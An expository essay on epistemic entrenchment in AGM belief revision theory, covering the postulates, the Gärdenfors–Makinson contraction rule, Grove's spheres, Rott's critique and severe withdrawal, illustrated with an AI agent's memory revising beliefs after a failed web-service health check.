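# Epistemic entrenchment: ordering beliefs for revision, and whether recency, centrality or confidence can supply the order

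## Why revising beliefs needs an ordering

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its mind when new information contradicts what it already believes. The field took shape in the mid-1980s out of computer scientists' long-standing need for procedures to update databases and philosophers' work in the 1970s, above all Isaac Levi's, on what makes a change of belief rational. The standard theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Epistemic entrenchment, a part of that theory, is a ranking of beliefs by how hard they are to give up. Gärdenfors and Makinson showed in 1988 that a suitable ranking determines the outcome of every change.

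Revising even a few beliefs can require a ranking. *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field by Almeida and Casals (2026), adapts an example from a textbook. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots, and so infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns that it is in Brazil. They cannot keep all three original beliefs, and logic gives them no reason to drop one rather than another.

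### Belief sets and belief bases

The theory represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences A if it cannot be false while every sentence in A is true, and Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of A. Every member of A is in Cn(A), and taking the consequences of Cn(A) adds nothing new. Adding sentences to A never removes a consequence, so an agent whose beliefs contradict each other can restore consistency only by giving up at least one of them.

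A belief set is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. No person or machine has beliefs like that, since the set is infinite and holding it would require perfect logical reasoning. Levi therefore interpreted the belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

A belief base is more realistic than a belief set because it contains only explicitly stored beliefs and is not closed under logical consequence. If the base contains "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet", the belief set it generates also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote Hamlet", but people believe the longer sentence only because they believe the shorter one. If they give up the shorter one, they should normally give up the longer one too.

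Two agents can have different bases but the same belief set, and they may then react differently to the same news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example. Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob's are that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. On these questions they believe the same things. Both now learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, while Bob concludes that she won't. To tell them apart using belief sets alone, we have to add that Abe gives priority to Smith's vote and Bob to the link between her vote and the party's position.

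### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM theory has three operations on a belief set K.

Expansion adds a sentence p to a belief set K and removes nothing. The result, K + p, is the set of all consequences of K together with p. If p contradicts K, the result is useless, because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic and the agent ends up believing every sentence in the language.

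Contraction removes a belief p from a belief set K. Deleting p alone is rarely enough, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it, so others must be removed until they no longer do. The resulting set is K ÷ p.

Revision adds p and removes enough other beliefs to keep the result, K ∗ p, consistent. An agent needs revision when it hears something that contradicts its beliefs.

Revision turns out to need no machinery of its own. Adding p causes trouble only if K implies not-p. So the agent can first contract by not-p, which clears the way, and then expand by p. Written out, with ¬ for "not", this is the Levi identity:

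K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Expansion is mechanical, so the agent makes all its choices during contraction, and a theory of which beliefs to give up is also a theory of how to revise. With belief sets, contraction has to come first. If the agent began by adding a p that contradicted its belief set, the result would be the single inconsistent belief set, from which it could not recover its earlier beliefs. A belief base allows either order, because an inconsistent base is still a particular list of sentences.

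### The postulates

AGM theory does not start from a procedure. It starts from conditions that any reasonable operation should meet, and then asks which procedures meet them. For revision there are six basic postulates:

- Closure: the result is itself a belief set.
- Success: the result contains the new belief.
- Inclusion: the result contains nothing that plain expansion by the new belief would not have produced.
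- Vacuity: if the new belief is consistent with the old ones, revision is just expansion, and nothing goes.
- Consistency: the result is consistent, unless the new belief contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent inputs lead to the same result.

The success postulate draws the most objections because it requires the agent to accept every input. Some variants of the theory let the agent refuse one.

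Contraction also has six basic postulates. Closure and Extensionality carry over. Success now requires that the result no longer imply p, unless p is a logical truth, to which every agent is always committed. Inclusion requires that contraction add no beliefs, and Vacuity that giving up something the agent never believed change nothing. The sixth, Recovery, is meant to prevent needless losses. It requires that an agent who gives up p and then simply adds it back regain every belief it had before.

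Recovery is the most disputed postulate in the field. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and gives up even the belief that she had a child. Later a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, which seems wrong. Recovery fails for belief bases, where another postulate, Relevance, serves a similar purpose. It lets an agent drop a stored belief only if that belief helps to imply the sentence the agent is giving up.

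The six basic postulates do little to constrain which beliefs the agent gives up, as Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) proved in *On the logic of theory change*. Their construction starts with the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. A selection function chooses at least one remainder, in any way at all, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share. They called this operation partial meet contraction and proved that the operations satisfying the six postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions. The selection function is described as picking the "best" remainders, but it may follow one preference when the agent gives up p and an unrelated one when the agent gives up q.

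The two supplementary postulates rule that out, and both concern conjunctions. For revision they are Superexpansion and Subexpansion. Together they mean that if q is consistent with the result of revising by p, then revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q. If q is inconsistent with that result, Superexpansion holds trivially. For contraction they are Conjunctive overlap and Conjunctive inclusion. Conjunctive overlap requires that a belief that survives contraction by p and contraction by q separately also survives contraction by "p and q". Conjunctive inclusion requires that if contraction by "p and q" removes p, it also removes every belief that contraction by p would remove.

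Giving up a conjunction forces a comparison. To stop believing "p and q" the agent must drop p or q or both, and whichever it drops was the easier to give up. Suppose these comparisons run in a circle, so that the agent drops only p when giving up "p and q", only q when giving up "q and s", and only s when giving up "s and p". The six basic postulates permit this, since they let the agent make each choice separately. Now have the agent give up "p and q and s". If p goes, the conjunction "s and p" has gone, so by Conjunctive inclusion everything that contraction by "s and p" removes must go, including s. By the same reasoning q goes next. Whichever belief goes first, all three end up gone. But q survived the contraction by "p and q", so by Conjunctive overlap, with some help from Recovery, it must survive here too. The circle is therefore impossible once all eight postulates hold.

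Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies all eight contraction postulates exactly when its selection function always chooses the best remainders by a single transitive preference relation. The belief revision theorist Hans Rott found a condition that shows the need for an ordering more plainly. Given the six basic postulates for revision, the two supplementary postulates hold exactly when, for any p and q, revising by "p or q" gives the same result as revising by p, the same result as revising by q, or only the beliefs common to both results. An agent who learns that "p or q" is true, without learning which, must therefore find p easier to accept, find q easier, or treat them as tied. Entrenchment expresses the same kind of preference by ranking sentences, and has five postulates of its own.

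### Beliefs as records in an agent's memory

A belief set is only a set of sentences, with no dates, sources or links attached, and AGM theory has no explicit representation of time. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools and works for a user over many sessions. Because the model does not retain one session in the next, developers give it an external store of records to write to and read from. In logical terms this store is a belief base, but its records usually come with a good deal of information beyond the sentences themselves.

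*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a memory system in which each record contains an entity, an attribute and a value, the period and conditions under which it holds, the evidence for it, a confidence, and a status such as "current" or "stale". Typed links connect a record to the ones that rest on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use records with a text, a timestamp, a source and similar links. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes records that carry a calibrated degree of belief. Omissions can matter just as much. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees repeated timeouts from an API and records only "API X failed", which discards the possibility that the failure was temporary.

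Recording what a belief rests on has helped agents withdraw it when that support fails. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied agents that decide whether to publish software packages and similar objects, and that remember which ones passed verification. A package can pass because its signing key is valid, and the key can be revoked weeks later in a notice that never mentions the package. In long simulated chats, an agent that stored facts separately published 62% of the objects whose failure lay in something they depended on. The figure fell to 0.3% when each stored verdict also listed the exact versions it rested on and the system withdrew any verdict whose support had failed. This gain depends on the system capturing the links. When users mentioned the relations in different sessions from the verdicts, the figure rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

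All three link-based systems handle problems that start with a premise and spread to the conclusions built on it. When a conclusion fails, however, the links lead back to every premise that could be at fault and do not show which are.

### A failed health check

Here is a small case of that kind. It borrows a port number and a colour preference from *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026), which describes a memory system that also keeps dates, links and scores. An agent looks after a web service. The example uses only four of the many records in its memory, though some of the others depend on these four. A record's in-degree is the number of other records that depend on it, and its confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that a model has assigned.

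| | Belief | Day recorded | In-degree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | The API listens on port 8080 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| b | The firewall lets port 8080 through | 6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| r | If a and b, the health check succeeds | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| d | The user prefers cool colours | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

From a, b and r the agent has concluded c: the health check succeeds. Then it runs the check, and the check fails.

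The agent must now revise by not-c. By the Levi identity, it first contracts by c. Removing c alone is not enough, because c would still follow from a, b and r, so the agent must also give up at least one of those three. The preference for cool colours, d, plays no part in deriving c, so by Relevance the agent should keep it, even though d has the lowest confidence of the four and nothing depends on it.

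Each way out is a different diagnosis, and a more definite one than it may look. Suppose the agent drops a and keeps b and r. From r and the failed check it follows that a and b are not both true, and since the agent still believes b, it must now believe that the API is not listening on port 8080. Perhaps someone moved it. If the agent drops b instead, the same steps lead to the belief that the firewall is blocking the port. If it drops r, it keeps both facts about the port, and it is committed to the view that an open port with the API listening on it is not enough for the check to succeed. The process may have hung, or the check may be calling the wrong address. These three diagnoses send an engineer to three different places. (There is a fourth suspicion, that the report of the failure is itself mistaken, but Success rules it out.)

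The agent could also be cautious and drop more than one record. The four records have three remainders with respect to c, each lacking exactly one of a, b and r, and a selection function may choose one, two or all three of them. This gives seven possible results, all of which satisfy the postulates for contracting a belief base. Choosing all three remainders avoids favouring any of a, b and r, but only the colour preference survives from the four records. The agent then believes that the check failed but has no view about the port, the firewall or how they bear on the check. On a belief set, the same policy would leave the agent with only what follows from the failed check, so it would lose even the user's colour preference.

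So the agent needs some reason to prefer one remainder to another, and the theory does not supply one. Almeida and Casals list this among the main obstacles to putting AGM into practice, because the theory requires a preference structure but gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. *Belief Revision*, a paper on the philosopher John Pollock's website, reports a common conviction that the choice of which beliefs to reject is "not logically determinate", and adds that orderings such as entrenchment could be taken to reflect personal preferences. But the health check does have a real cause, and an agent that blames the wrong record will repair something that works.

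## The Gärdenfors–Makinson construction

In the 1985 theory, the agent chooses among remainders of a belief set. Each remainder is an infinite set of sentences, and finding the relevant remainders can take an enormous amount of computation. In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson compared single sentences instead. Their entrenchment ordering covers every sentence in the language, and a one-line rule turns it into a contraction. Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi had a similar idea in 1983. They used priorities among database entries to update the database, but proposed no axioms for those priorities.

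Gärdenfors explained the approach in a 1992 introduction to the field, also titled *Belief Revision*. The ordering needs no numbers, only a comparison of any two sentences that ranks one as harder to give up or the two as tied. Each ordering applies to one particular belief set, so an agent that changes its beliefs needs a new ordering, which the 1988 construction does not supply. The construction does not depend on what makes a belief hard to give up.

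### The five postulates

Write p ≤ q for "q is at least as entrenched as p", and p < q for "q is strictly more entrenched than p". An entrenchment ordering has to satisfy five postulates:

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ s, then p ≤ s. A relation without this property would not be a ranking.
- Dominance: if p entails q, then p ≤ q. An agent can give up p and go on believing q. It cannot give up q and go on believing p, so giving up q is the bigger change.
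- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ "p and q", or q ≤ "p and q". Giving up a conjunction means giving up one of its halves, so it is at least as hard as giving up whichever half goes.
- Minimality: if the agent's beliefs are consistent, the sentences at the very bottom of the ordering are exactly the ones it does not believe.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the very top. These are the sentences an agent will keep whatever it learns.

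Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991) point out in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision* that minimality is more of a convention than a principle. Asking how hard it would be to give up a sentence one does not believe makes little sense, but the mathematics is tidier if every sentence has a place in the order, so the unbelieved sentences all share the lowest place.

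Dominance ranks vague beliefs at least as high as the precise ones that entail them, which can seem backwards at first. In an example from Gärdenfors's introduction, someone believes that all European swans are white and then catches a black one. They have to give up the generalisation, but they may want to keep "all European swans except this one are white", which the generalisation entails. This requires the weaker sentence to have its own rank, which under Dominance can be higher than the original's but never lower.

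Dominance and Conjunctiveness together imply that a conjunction ranks exactly as high as its lowest-ranked conjunct, however many conjuncts it has. "p and q" entails both p and q, so by Dominance it ranks no higher than either. By Conjunctiveness, it ranks at least as high as one of them.

It also follows that the agent can compare any two sentences p and q. By Conjunctiveness, either p ≤ "p and q" or q ≤ "p and q". In the first case, "p and q" entails q, so Dominance gives "p and q" ≤ q, and Transitivity then gives p ≤ q. In the second case, the same steps give q ≤ p. An agent that obeys the postulates must therefore rank its belief about a port number against its belief about the user's favourite colours, even if only as a tie. This is a strong requirement, and Lindström and Rabinowicz weaken Conjunctiveness so that some beliefs can be incomparable.

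It also follows that, for any sentence p, the sentences ranked strictly above p form a belief set, meaning a set closed under logical consequence. If some of these sentences together entail q, their conjunction ranks as high as the weakest of them, and q ranks at least as high as the conjunction, so q is in the set too. Of any two such sets, one contains the other. Lindström and Rabinowicz call these belief sets fallbacks, since they are what the agent has left after discarding everything below some standard of firmness.

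### The contraction rule

Suppose the agent wants to give up p. Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule is that it keeps another belief q exactly when

p < "p or q"

If p is a logical truth, the contraction gives up nothing. The rule does not use the rank of q, although the obvious rule would have been to keep q when q ranks above p. Gärdenfors calls the comparison "somewhat counterintuitive".

The construction uses the disjunction "p or q" because of Recovery. Suppose the agent believes q and gives up p. Recovery requires that adding p back restore q, so the agent must have kept "if p, then q". Together with "p or q", this entails q, since "if p, then q" covers the case where p is true and "p or q" covers the case where p is false. Since q also entails "p or q", the agent keeps q exactly when it keeps "p or q".

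An agent giving up p must also either keep or give up "p or q". Since p entails "p or q", believing p is logically the same as believing both, so giving up p means giving up their conjunction. The agent must give up p, but keeps "p or q" only if it is harder to give up than p, which is the condition in the rule. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, note that Gärdenfors and Makinson's own argument for the rule also depends on the disputed Recovery postulate.

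The rule has a reading that does not mention Recovery. "p or q" is logically equivalent to "if p is false, then q", so the agent keeps q if it is more sure of this conditional than of p. This gives the right result in two extreme cases. If q entails p, then "p or q" is equivalent to p and cannot rank above it, so the agent always gives up q. If q is a conditional of the form "if p, then s", then "p or q" is a logical truth, which ranks above everything else, so the agent always keeps q.

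Conversely, the agent's contractions determine the ordering. If the agent drops p when it gives up "p and q", then q was at least as entrenched as p. In symbols, p ≤ q exactly when p is not in K ÷ (p and q), or when "p and q" is a logical truth and cannot be given up.

Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that these two definitions give a one-to-one correspondence between the orderings that satisfy the five postulates and the contractions that satisfy all eight AGM postulates. If we apply the contraction rule to such an ordering, the ordering read off from the resulting contraction is the original one. The rule also recovers any such contraction from the ordering read off from it. Through the Levi identity, the ordering determines every revision as well.

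An agent can therefore obey the AGM postulates without storing a ranking, and an observer could still reconstruct one from how the agent changes its mind. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, compares this with revealed preference in economics, where economists infer people's preferences from their choices.

### Grove's spheres

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, restated the theory in terms of possible worlds, which makes it much easier to picture. A possible world here is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. An agent's beliefs rule out some worlds and leave others open. Grove put the open worlds at the centre and arranged the rest around them in nested spheres, with the worlds the agent finds more plausible closer in. The idea came from the philosopher David Lewis, who had used spheres around a single world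 to analyse sentences like "if I had struck the match, it would have lit".

Number the spheres outward from 0 and give each world the number of the smallest sphere that contains it. Then the whole theory comes down to looking for the nearest world of some kind:

- A sentence is as entrenched as the rank of the nearest world where it is false.
- To revise by p, the agent goes to the nearest worlds where p is true and believes whatever holds in all of them.
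- To contract by p, it adds the nearest worlds where p is false to the ones it already holds open.

The postulates are now easy to check. If p entails q, then p is false wherever q is false, so the nearest world where p is false is at least as close as the nearest world where q is false, which gives Dominance. A conjunction is false wherever either conjunct is false, so its nearest false world is the nearer of the conjuncts' nearest false worlds, which gives Conjunctiveness. A sentence the agent does not believe is false in some world at the centre, so it has rank 0. Only a logical truth is false in no world, so only logical truths have the highest rank.

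The distances of worlds also explain the disjunction in the contraction rule. "p or q" is false only where p and q are both false. If the nearest such world is farther out than the nearest world where p is false, then q is true in all the nearest worlds where p is false. Those are the worlds the agent adds when it gives up p, so it keeps q.

Grove proved that the operations generated by spheres are exactly those that satisfy the AGM postulates. His proof that every system of spheres satisfies them contained a mistake. *On An Error In Grove's Proof* identified it nearly a decade later and repaired it in two ways, so the result still holds.

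### The failed check, with spheres

In the failed health check example, suppose that b, the belief about the firewall, is beyond doubt, perhaps because an engineer has just tested the firewall by hand. Then r amounts to "if a, then c" (if the API listens on port 8080, the check succeeds). Only a and c can vary, which gives four possible worlds. The agent believes both, so the world where both are true is at the centre. The ranks of the other three depend on what else the agent thinks.

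Suppose first that a careless team runs the service. They sometimes move the API to another port and don't always remember to update the health check, so if the API has moved, the agent has no idea whether the check will succeed. But it thinks it very unlikely that the API is on the expected port and the check fails anyway.

Now suppose the team is careful. They also move the API from time to time, but they always update the check when they do. A move would make the check fail only if they made an unusual slip, so the agent would sooner believe the process has hung. The table gives the ranks for both teams.

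| World | Careless team | Careful team |
|---|---|---|
| API on 8080, check succeeds (a, c) | 0 | 0 |
| API elsewhere, check succeeds (not-a, c) | 1 | 1 |
| API elsewhere, check fails (not-a, not-c) | 1 | 3 |
| API on 8080, check fails (a, not-c) | 2 | 2 |

The two rankings differ only in the world where the API has moved and the check fails. Each sentence gets its entrenchment from the nearest world where it is false:

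| Sentence | Careless team | Careful team |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| r (if a, then c) | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 2 |
| a or c | 1 | 3 |
| if c, then a | 1 | 1 |

In the careless team's case, the agent learns that the check has failed. The nearest world where the check fails has rank 1, and in it the API is on another port, so the agent gives up a, keeps r, and concludes that someone has moved the API.

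The contraction rule gives the same answer. To give up c, the agent compares c with "c or a". Both rank 1, so it drops a. It then compares c with "c or r", which is equivalent to r because c entails r. Since c ranks 1 and r ranks 2, it keeps r. It also keeps "if c, then a", because "c or (if c, then a)" is a logical truth. The agent is left believing that the API is on port 8080 if and only if the check succeeds. Together with the news that the check failed, this implies that the API is not on 8080.

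So far this matches what most people would expect from an ordering of beliefs. The port number has rank 1 and the rule has rank 2. Together they conflict with the evidence, so the agent drops the port number, which ranks lower.

### Why the lowest-ranked belief can stay

With the careful team, a still has rank 1 and r still has rank 2. But the nearest world where the check fails is now the one where the API is on port 8080, at rank 2. Following the theory exactly, the agent keeps a and gives up r, even though r is more entrenched.

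Rott published an example with exactly this structure, as the second of several observations meant to overturn a common description of belief revision theory. Writers on the subject, including Rott himself, had long said that the theory tells agents to give up their least entrenched beliefs. Gärdenfors and Makinson also wrote in 1988 that the beliefs given up are "those having the lowest degrees of epistemic entrenchment". Rott had no objection to the formal theory, but he thought this description of it was wrong.

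The example involves no paradox, since a belief's rank reflects how easily it could be false rather than how likely its falsity is to explain a particular failure. The belief about the port ranks low because the team sometimes moves the API. But the check still works after a move, so a failed check is no evidence of one.

The comparison between a and r determines what the agent would do if it learned only that a and r are not both true. For the careful team, the nearest world consistent with that information is the one where the API has moved and the check succeeds, so the agent would drop a and keep r. The failed check provides more information than that, so the comparison doesn't determine how the agent would respond to it.

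According to Lindström and Rabinowicz's general test, after learning p, the agent believes q exactly when "if p, then q" is more entrenched than "if p, then not q". For the failed check, we compare "if the check fails, the API is on 8080" with "if the check fails, the API is not on 8080". The first is equivalent to "a or c", which has rank 1 for the careless team and rank 3 for the careful team. The second is the contrapositive of r, so it has rank 2 for both teams. The agent therefore concludes that the API has moved under the careless team's ranking, but still believes that it is on 8080 under the careful team's.

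The folklore is right in a special case. Rott points out that if two beliefs are jointly equivalent to the sentence the agent has to give up, and one ranks below the other, the agent gives up the lower one. The beliefs r and "a or c" are such a pair, since together they are equivalent to c. The beliefs a and r are not, because together they entail a as well as c. However, a and r are the beliefs in the agent's memory, and people would rarely think to record "a or c".

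With a and c true at the centre, there are thirteen ways to order the other three worlds, counting ties, and each gives an entrenchment ordering that satisfies the five postulates. When the check fails, five of them lead the agent to give up a alone, five lead it to give up r alone, and three lead it to give up both. In seven of the thirteen, a ranks below r. The agent gives up a alone in five of these, both in one, and r alone in one, which is the careful team's ordering. So knowing that a ranks below r is not enough to determine what the agent gives up, though it would be a fair guide if all thirteen orderings were equally likely.

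If r ranks strictly below a, however, the agent always gives up r and keeps a. The asymmetry comes from Dominance. Since c entails r, r cannot rank below c. Since a and r together entail c, c cannot rank below the weaker of the two, which is r. So r and c tie, and an agent who gives up c must also give up r.

Rott proved that pairs like a and r exist in a very wide range of revisions. If the news contradicts a belief that is not among the agent's least entrenched, and the revised beliefs include something that does not follow from the news alone, then there are always two beliefs that jointly rule out the news, though neither does so alone, such that the agent keeps the less entrenched and drops the more entrenched. The proof constructs these two beliefs out of others, so they may be artificial sentences that no one would store. But for the careful team, one way of applying Rott's method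 gives exactly a and r.

One could object that Rott's surprising results are to be expected, because Rott takes an ordering designed for one method and judges it by the standards of another. Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule does not tell the agent to look for conflicting beliefs and drop the lowest. The method that does is safe contraction, which Alchourrón and Makinson published in 1985. To give up c by safe contraction, the agent finds every minimal set of beliefs that entails c, meaning every set that entails c but would not if any member were missing. The agent then marks the lowest-ranked members of each set as unsafe and believes only what follows from the remaining beliefs.

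Rott answers that it makes no difference. He had proved earlier that safe contraction, when it uses an entrenchment ordering, gives exactly the same result as the Gärdenfors–Makinson rule. Surprisingly, the agent ends up with a and without r, even though a is the lower of the two in the minimal set they form that entails c. That set makes a unsafe, but r and "a or c" also form a minimal set that entails c, and r is the lower of those two, so r is unsafe as well. The agent recovers a because it follows from two safe sentences, "a or c" and "if c, then a". The second is true whenever c is false, so it can never help to prove c. It therefore belongs to none of the minimal sets and is safe despite its low rank.

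I find Rott's reply convincing, and it shows a risk for agents with a real memory. In the safe contraction, a survives only because the agent can derive it again from sentences it never explicitly stored. An agent that ran the same procedure on its records alone would find just one conflicting set, drop a, and have nothing to derive it from. It would then search for the API even though the API had not moved.

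### Severe withdrawal

The obvious rule, which keeps q when q ranks above p, also has defenders. Rott and Pagnucco studied it as severe withdrawal, and Isaac Levi independently arrived at the same operation, which he called mild contraction. In Grove's picture, an agent using this rule to give up p goes out to the nearest sphere that contains a world where p is false and admits every world in that sphere. Under the Gärdenfors–Makinson rule, the agent admits only the worlds in that sphere where p is false, leaving out others that are just as close or closer. Rott and Pagnucco object that an agent that admits one world should also admit every world it finds at least as plausible.

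For the careful team, an agent that gives up c by severe withdrawal keeps only what ranks above 2, so it loses both a and r but keeps "a or c". If it then learns that the check failed, it can infer from "a or c" and not-c that the API is on port 8080. This restores a, and the agent ends up with the same beliefs as under the Gärdenfors–Makinson rule. Rott proved that the two rules lead to the same revisions for every ordering, so an agent that only revises can use whichever is simpler.

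The two rules give different results when an agent gives up a belief without learning the opposite. Suppose the agent that works with the careless team finds out that the log of successful health checks is unreliable, and so stops believing c. Under either rule it also stops believing a. Later it learns that the check did succeed. Under the Gärdenfors–Makinson rule it had kept "if c, then a", so it again believes that the API is on port 8080. After a severe withdrawal it had kept only r, so it learns nothing about the port. Severe withdrawal violates Recovery, which seems an advantage in cases like this one.

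Severe withdrawal has a drawback called expulsiveness: for any two beliefs p and q that are not logical truths, giving up at least one always removes the other. This is because q survives the loss of p only if q ranks above p, and p survives the loss of q only if p ranks above q, which cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of them. The Gärdenfors–Makinson rule allows it for both, provided that "the car is there or Shakespeare wrote the play" ranks above each belief.

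Rott and Pagnucco concede that expulsiveness is undesirable and call it a "bitter pill" that comes with their principles. Lindström and Rabinowicz suggested that a reasonable contraction should lie between the two rules, and Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) develop a family of operations that do so, the ring withdrawals. The encyclopedia's entry, revised in July 2026, still lists finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that does not satisfy Recovery as an open problem.

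## What makes one belief more entrenched than another

An ordering in which all beliefs tie satisfies the five postulates. In Grove's picture, it puts the worlds the agent holds open at the centre and every other world in a single ring around them. When the health check fails, the agent keeps only what follows from the news, just as if it had chosen every remainder of the belief set. The postulates also allow the orderings for the careful and careless teams, so the agent needs some idea of what entrenchment measures to choose among them. Gärdenfors, Levi and Rott each gave a different answer.

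### Explanatory power and informational value

Gärdenfors (1984), in *Epistemic importance and minimal changes of belief*, tied the ordering to how important a belief is to the agent who holds it. In the 1988 work, importance depends on explanatory power and informational value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more entrenched belief as one that is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature explains many more facts than a single observation does, so an agent that has to choose between them should generally keep the law.

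In the health check example, r is the closest to a law, since the agent uses it to predict the result of every check. The beliefs a and b are single facts about one port. Gärdenfors's account therefore implies that the agent should keep r and give up a or b, but it provides little basis for choosing between them.

The most obvious measure of informational value reverses the entrenchment ordering. *Why Believability Cannot Explain Belief Revision* (Hasson and Johnson-Laird, 2003) sets out a standard definition on which a statement is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. "The API listens on port 8080 and the firewall lets it through" is then more informative than either half, but Dominance says it can't be more entrenched than either half. Measuring what the agent loses by giving a statement up avoids this problem. To give up the conjunction, the agent need only give up the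 half whose loss matters less, whereas giving up either half means losing the conjunction as well.

A more serious problem is that usefulness is not evidence of truth. Suppose the API is on port 8080 and the firewall is open, but the process has hung. Then r is false, however much the agent relies on it. An agent that protects r because it explains a lot will send an engineer to look for a new port number that doesn't exist.

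Useful rules are often well tested, since every successful prediction is a small piece of evidence, but then the record of success, rather than its usefulness, is the reason to trust the rule. A rule that the agent wrote down yesterday and has already built a dozen plans on is just as useful and has no such record. Gärdenfors did not really try to answer this objection. His 1988 book, *Knowledge in Flux*, argues that an account of how beliefs should change can do without truth and falsity. That may be a reasonable limit for a theory of rational change, but an agent that has to repair a web service can't ignore whether its beliefs are true.

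### Laws and their instances

Klee (2000), in *Problems with formal models of epistemic entrenchment as applied to scientific theories*, also took entrenchment to order a theory's propositions by importance. Klee argued that, on this reading, three proposed postulates give bizarre results. Noncovering implies that no scientific law is more entrenched than any of its instances. Continuing up implies that two instances of the same law must differ in entrenchment, and continuing down implies that any two laws must differ. Klee also argued that the last two postulates each lead to incoherence.

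None of these is among Gärdenfors and Makinson's five postulates, but one of the five, Dominance, implies that a law cannot be more entrenched than its instances. "All metals expand when heated" entails "if anyone heats this copper rod, it expands", so the law cannot outrank the claim about the rod. That is absurd if the ranking measures importance, because physicists care far more about the law than about the rod.

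This ranking is not absurd if it measures how hard a belief is to give up, because the claim about the rod, like the weaker claim about swans, can survive the loss of the generalisation. Laws can still outrank facts they don't entail, such as that the rod is copper. Likewise, in the health check example, neither r nor a entails the other.

One could also change what counts as a law. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, point out that people can deny a rule by adding a condition to it, or by treating it as a default that holds most of the time. A law that holds only "normally" does not entail each of its instances, so it could rank above any of them. But the agent would then need a logic that can handle "normally", which the classical logic behind the AGM theory cannot do.

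Klee's other two results do not apply to the five postulates, because the postulates allow an ordering in which all laws and all their instances tie. Alchourrón and Makinson used two conditions, continuing up and continuing down, in their 1985 work on safe contraction. Under continuing up, if p < q and q entails s, then p < s. Under continuing down, if p entails q and q < s, then p < s. Every entrenchment ordering satisfies both conditions, including the one where all beliefs tie, so Klee's results would need a stronger version of the conditions or a further assumption.

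### Certainty and cost

Levi agreed with Gärdenfors that informational value should decide which beliefs to give up, but distinguished it from certainty. On Levi's view, an agent assigns probability 1 to everything it fully believes and does not treat any of it as possibly false. Yet it would give up some of these beliefs much more readily than others. Since the agent is equally certain of them all, the difference lies in how much valuable information it would lose by giving each one up.

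On this view, the risk of error can be left out of account because an agent can acquire a false belief only by adding one. Contraction adds no beliefs, so it carries no risk of error, and the only loss is the information it removes.

The argument is sound for contraction, but a surprised agent also adds the new information after removing a belief. In the health check example, each choice of what to remove then commits the agent to a different diagnosis, which may be false. When the agent compares how much it would lose by each removal, it is therefore also choosing between two diagnoses, and the size of the loss is a poor guide to which one is true.

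An agent can avoid this by giving up both a and r and then investigating. Levi's theory recommends doing so when the two losses are equally bad, but not when one is slightly worse than the other.

Levi's distinction is useful for sorting the scores in an agent's memory. In-degree gives some indication of how much would be lost by giving up a belief, while a confidence score is meant to measure how certain the belief is. The two can disagree, as in the health check example, where a has the higher in-degree and b the higher confidence. A single entrenchment ordering can't follow both scores there, because it ranks a against b only once.

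### A disposition to give things up

Rott takes entrenchment to be a disposition. On this reading, "q is more entrenched than p" means that if the agent learned that p and q are not both true, it would keep q and give up p. The belief q need not have more of any further property, such as explanatory power. Rott's account takes Gärdenfors and Makinson's method for deriving an ordering from an agent's contractions and treats it as an account of what entrenchment is. This gives a clear meaning to odd comparisons, such as between a port number and a colour preference.

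An entrenchment ordering derived from an agent's choices about which beliefs to give up does not explain those choices. If the agent learns that p and q are not both true and gives up p, saying that p was less entrenched only restates that it gave up p and kept q.

The dispositional reading explains no more when the news is something else, like the failed check. By Lindström and Rabinowicz's test, the agent goes on believing that the API is on 8080 when "if the check fails, the API is on 8080" is more entrenched than "if the check fails, the API is not on 8080". On the dispositional reading, the agent would keep the first conditional if it learned that the two are not both true. But they are both true exactly when the check succeeds, so this is the same as learning that the check failed. The reading therefore explains what the agent believes after a failed check by what it would believe after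 a failed check. The same thing happens with any news that contradicts the agent's beliefs.

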